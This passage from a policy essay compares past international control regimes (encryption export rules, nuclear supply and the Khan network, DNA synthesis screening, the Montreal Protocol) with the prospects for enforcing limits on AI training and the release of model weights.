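Scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect the emissions without China's permission because the gas drifted to them. A data centre's heat and electricity use might reveal its size from outside, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Detection also took much longer than a frontier training run, which takes months. About six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the study that traced it to Shandong and Hebei.

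### American encryption controls

For most of the Cold War, the United States classed encryption as a weapon for export purposes, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign sale. The controls helped American intelligence agencies keep reading other countries' messages. Few private companies anywhere made encryption products, and America's allies coordinated their export rules with Washington. Diffie and Landau, two critics of the controls, concede in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

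It came under pressure in the 1990s, when businesses needed encryption to sell things over the internet. In 1992 the government agreed to approve some software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about a trillion, which a personal computer of the time could try in roughly a month. A 56-bit key takes

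2^(56 − 40) = 65,536

times as long. Customers soon wanted 128 bits, and strong encryption cost no more to run than weak encryption, so they had no reason to settle for the legal American version.

People abroad could also get encryption without buying it. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government didn't challenge it. Programmers abroad could also add encryption to an open-source operating system that had left the United States without it.

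Foreign companies filled the rest of the gap. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. They also cite the German company Brokat, which offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers and won half of the European internet banking market. Americans for Computer Privacy, which had an interest in looser controls, helped fund the survey. The number of products is also weak evidence of sales. A 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets, and that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised.

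The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) reproduces a 1996 order in which the US president determined that exporting encryption could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. Officials were free to ignore those products when deciding on a licence. DeepSeek's release policy does nearly the opposite, easing the review of a model once a stronger one is public. The order avoided a race to match the least careful supplier, but American companies lost business and foreign buyers could still get strong encryption.

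The American government then tried to bring in the other suppliers. In December 1998, the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to exempt mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. The American government hoped the other members would control anything stronger. But each country could decide for itself, and European governments moved away from such controls after reports that the United States was spying on their commercial communications. In January 2000, the American government largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export. People who posted open-source encryption online now only had to notify the government.

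Besides public code and foreign suppliers, Diffie and Landau point to a free-speech lawsuit, pressure from Congress and the government's own wish to buy secure commercial software as reasons for the retreat. The Bureau of Export Administration still called the remaining controls effective, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, but it admitted that open-source products were harder to control.

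Encryption differs from AI mainly in the resources needed to make a new product. One programmer could write an encryption program that met the highest standard of the day, and anyone could run it on a home computer. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a rival to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The parallel is closer for publishing weights. If the automatic licences that China has promised for open-source work require only registration, its draft export rules would resemble the American notification rule of 2000.

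### Nuclear supply and the Khan network

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Members may export nuclear material to these countries only if inspectors can check how they use it.

The exchange is enforceable because bombs need rare materials. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons designers usually want uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. Producing that much takes roughly six tonnes of natural uranium if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. Six tonnes isn't much, but enrichment plants are scarce, and one typically needs thousands of precisely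 made centrifuges. The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel, which also takes large, specialised facilities.

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for exports. France took part from the start, although it didn't join the treaty until 1992. An agreement among suppliers can therefore include an important country that has not joined the wider treaty. This would be useful for AI chips, since only a few countries make them or the machines that produce them.

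Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around these controls. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan, another country that never signed the treaty, used them to build its own enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They bought parts from workshops and middlemen in several countries, many of them treaty members, and the parts often looked like ordinary industrial goods. The network collapsed after officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed on television the following February.

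Iran and Libya were members of the treaty, but access to civilian technology hadn't stopped them from breaking its rules. Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and the network worked elsewhere. But Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003, after years of buying designs and parts. A developer who steals an AI company's training methods is in a similar position, because the methods are of limited use without the chips. Someone who downloads a model's weights is much better off than Libya was, because the weights are the finished product and the only remaining obstacle is the hardware to run them.

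Exporters have also weakened the penalty for staying out. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which had kept its nuclear weapons and hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India was a large market and a useful partner for the United States. China is a huge market and one of the two leading producers of AI, so countries would find it even harder to keep excluding it.

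Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend countries that might otherwise have built their own.

### Voluntary screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason. Most of the large ones do this voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common screening protocol, and the consortium has long said that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The industry's own figure could overstate the protection, because a small company can still make a dangerous sequence.

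An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. If one supplier in five doesn't, an attacker who tries suppliers at random has a 67% chance of finding one within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten. The real odds could be lower, since some companies outside the consortium also screen, or higher, since an attacker can look for the ones that don't.

Non-members also put pressure on the members. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip these checks may win the order. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory. He has a commercial interest in this, because competitors who don't screen would lose their cost advantage, but that advantage is also the problem with a voluntary standard.

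US policy on nucleic acid screening has moved slowly and with setbacks. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a screening requirement for federally funded research, which an executive order disrupted in May 2025. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House whether they had done so. A stricter standard, due to apply from 13 October 2026, would require companies to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance still hadn't appeared on 2 October.

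The US government finally published a national policy on 5 November. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both customers and orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but points out that it covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA. An attacker could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers only new desktop machines, so the many already in use remain a risk.

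Anyone who doesn't receive federal money can still buy synthetic DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with an existing text. A Senate bill introduced in January would require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

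Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that requirements for selling in the United States may still lead foreign companies to screen without a treaty. This resembles the Montreal threat, except that the pressure comes from one large market instead of many member countries. It should work well on a company that wants American customers, but a supplier that sells cheaply elsewhere has little to lose. The same is true of an AI developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing.

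### Which conditions hold for AI?

These agreements were easier to enforce because an input was scarce, others could detect violations, staying outside carried a penalty and joining brought a benefit.

| Case | Scarce input | Detectable violations | Penalty for outsiders | Benefit for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | Yes, from abroad but slowly | Loss of trade | Payments for poorer countries |
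| Encryption controls | No, by the 1990s | Rarely | None | None; exporters lost sales |
| Nuclear supply | Yes | Often, at declared sites | Loss of civilian supplies, with exceptions | Civilian technology |
| DNA screening | Partly | With difficulty | Loss of some American customers | Access to those customers |
| Training large models | Yes | Probably, with inspectors | Loss of chips | Possible, but nobody has agreed one |
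| Copying weights | No | Rarely | Almost none | Almost none |

Training a large model looks most like nuclear enrichment, because a developer needs a lot of specialised equipment that few companies make. Refusing to sell chips to outsiders also passes Barrett's test of credibility. If members had agreed to stop training larger models, they wouldn't want to sell chips to a country that was still training them, just as members of the Montreal Protocol didn't want foreign CFCs. Chip companies would object, but their governments would have a good reason to overrule them.

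The Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions worked because countries could avoid them by joining. American chip controls apply to Chinese companies whatever China agrees to, so they currently give China no reason to accept a limit on training. If the United States relaxed the controls in return for a limit, renting China access to monitored chips would be safer than selling them, because China would immediately lose rented chips if it left the agreement but keep any it had bought. The controls may also become less effective over time, because they give Huawei an opportunity to grow, as American encryption controls did for foreign competitors.

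Copying model weights looks even harder to control than encryption was in the 1990s. Nobody sells the copies, so there is no trade to ban, and a person who downloads a model at home leaves little for a foreign government to find. Even if a very large majority of countries cooperated, it wouldn't help much, because people could get the weights from the rest, just as buyers can order from the one DNA supplier in five that doesn't screen.

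The first publication of a model's weights is different because the developer needs chips and usually wants paying customers, and governments can threaten to cut off both. They would also know about a violation the same day, whereas tracing the CFC-11 took six years. However, China could repair most of the damage from CFC-11 by closing factories, and no government can do anything similar after a release. The penalty would therefore have to be frightening enough that developers never tested it. Alibaba or Moonshot would be easier to deter than a small laboratory that already has the chips it needs and doesn't care about foreign sales.

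Barrett advised against addressing climate change through a single treaty, because its enforcement would be only as good as its weakest part. He wanted separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with a penalty that suited it. For AI, governments could back a limit on training by restricting the supply of chips, and a biological release standard by restricting access to markets and hosting companies. If they combined the two in one treaty, their inability to stop people copying weights could become an argument against the training limit, which they have a much better chance of enforcing.
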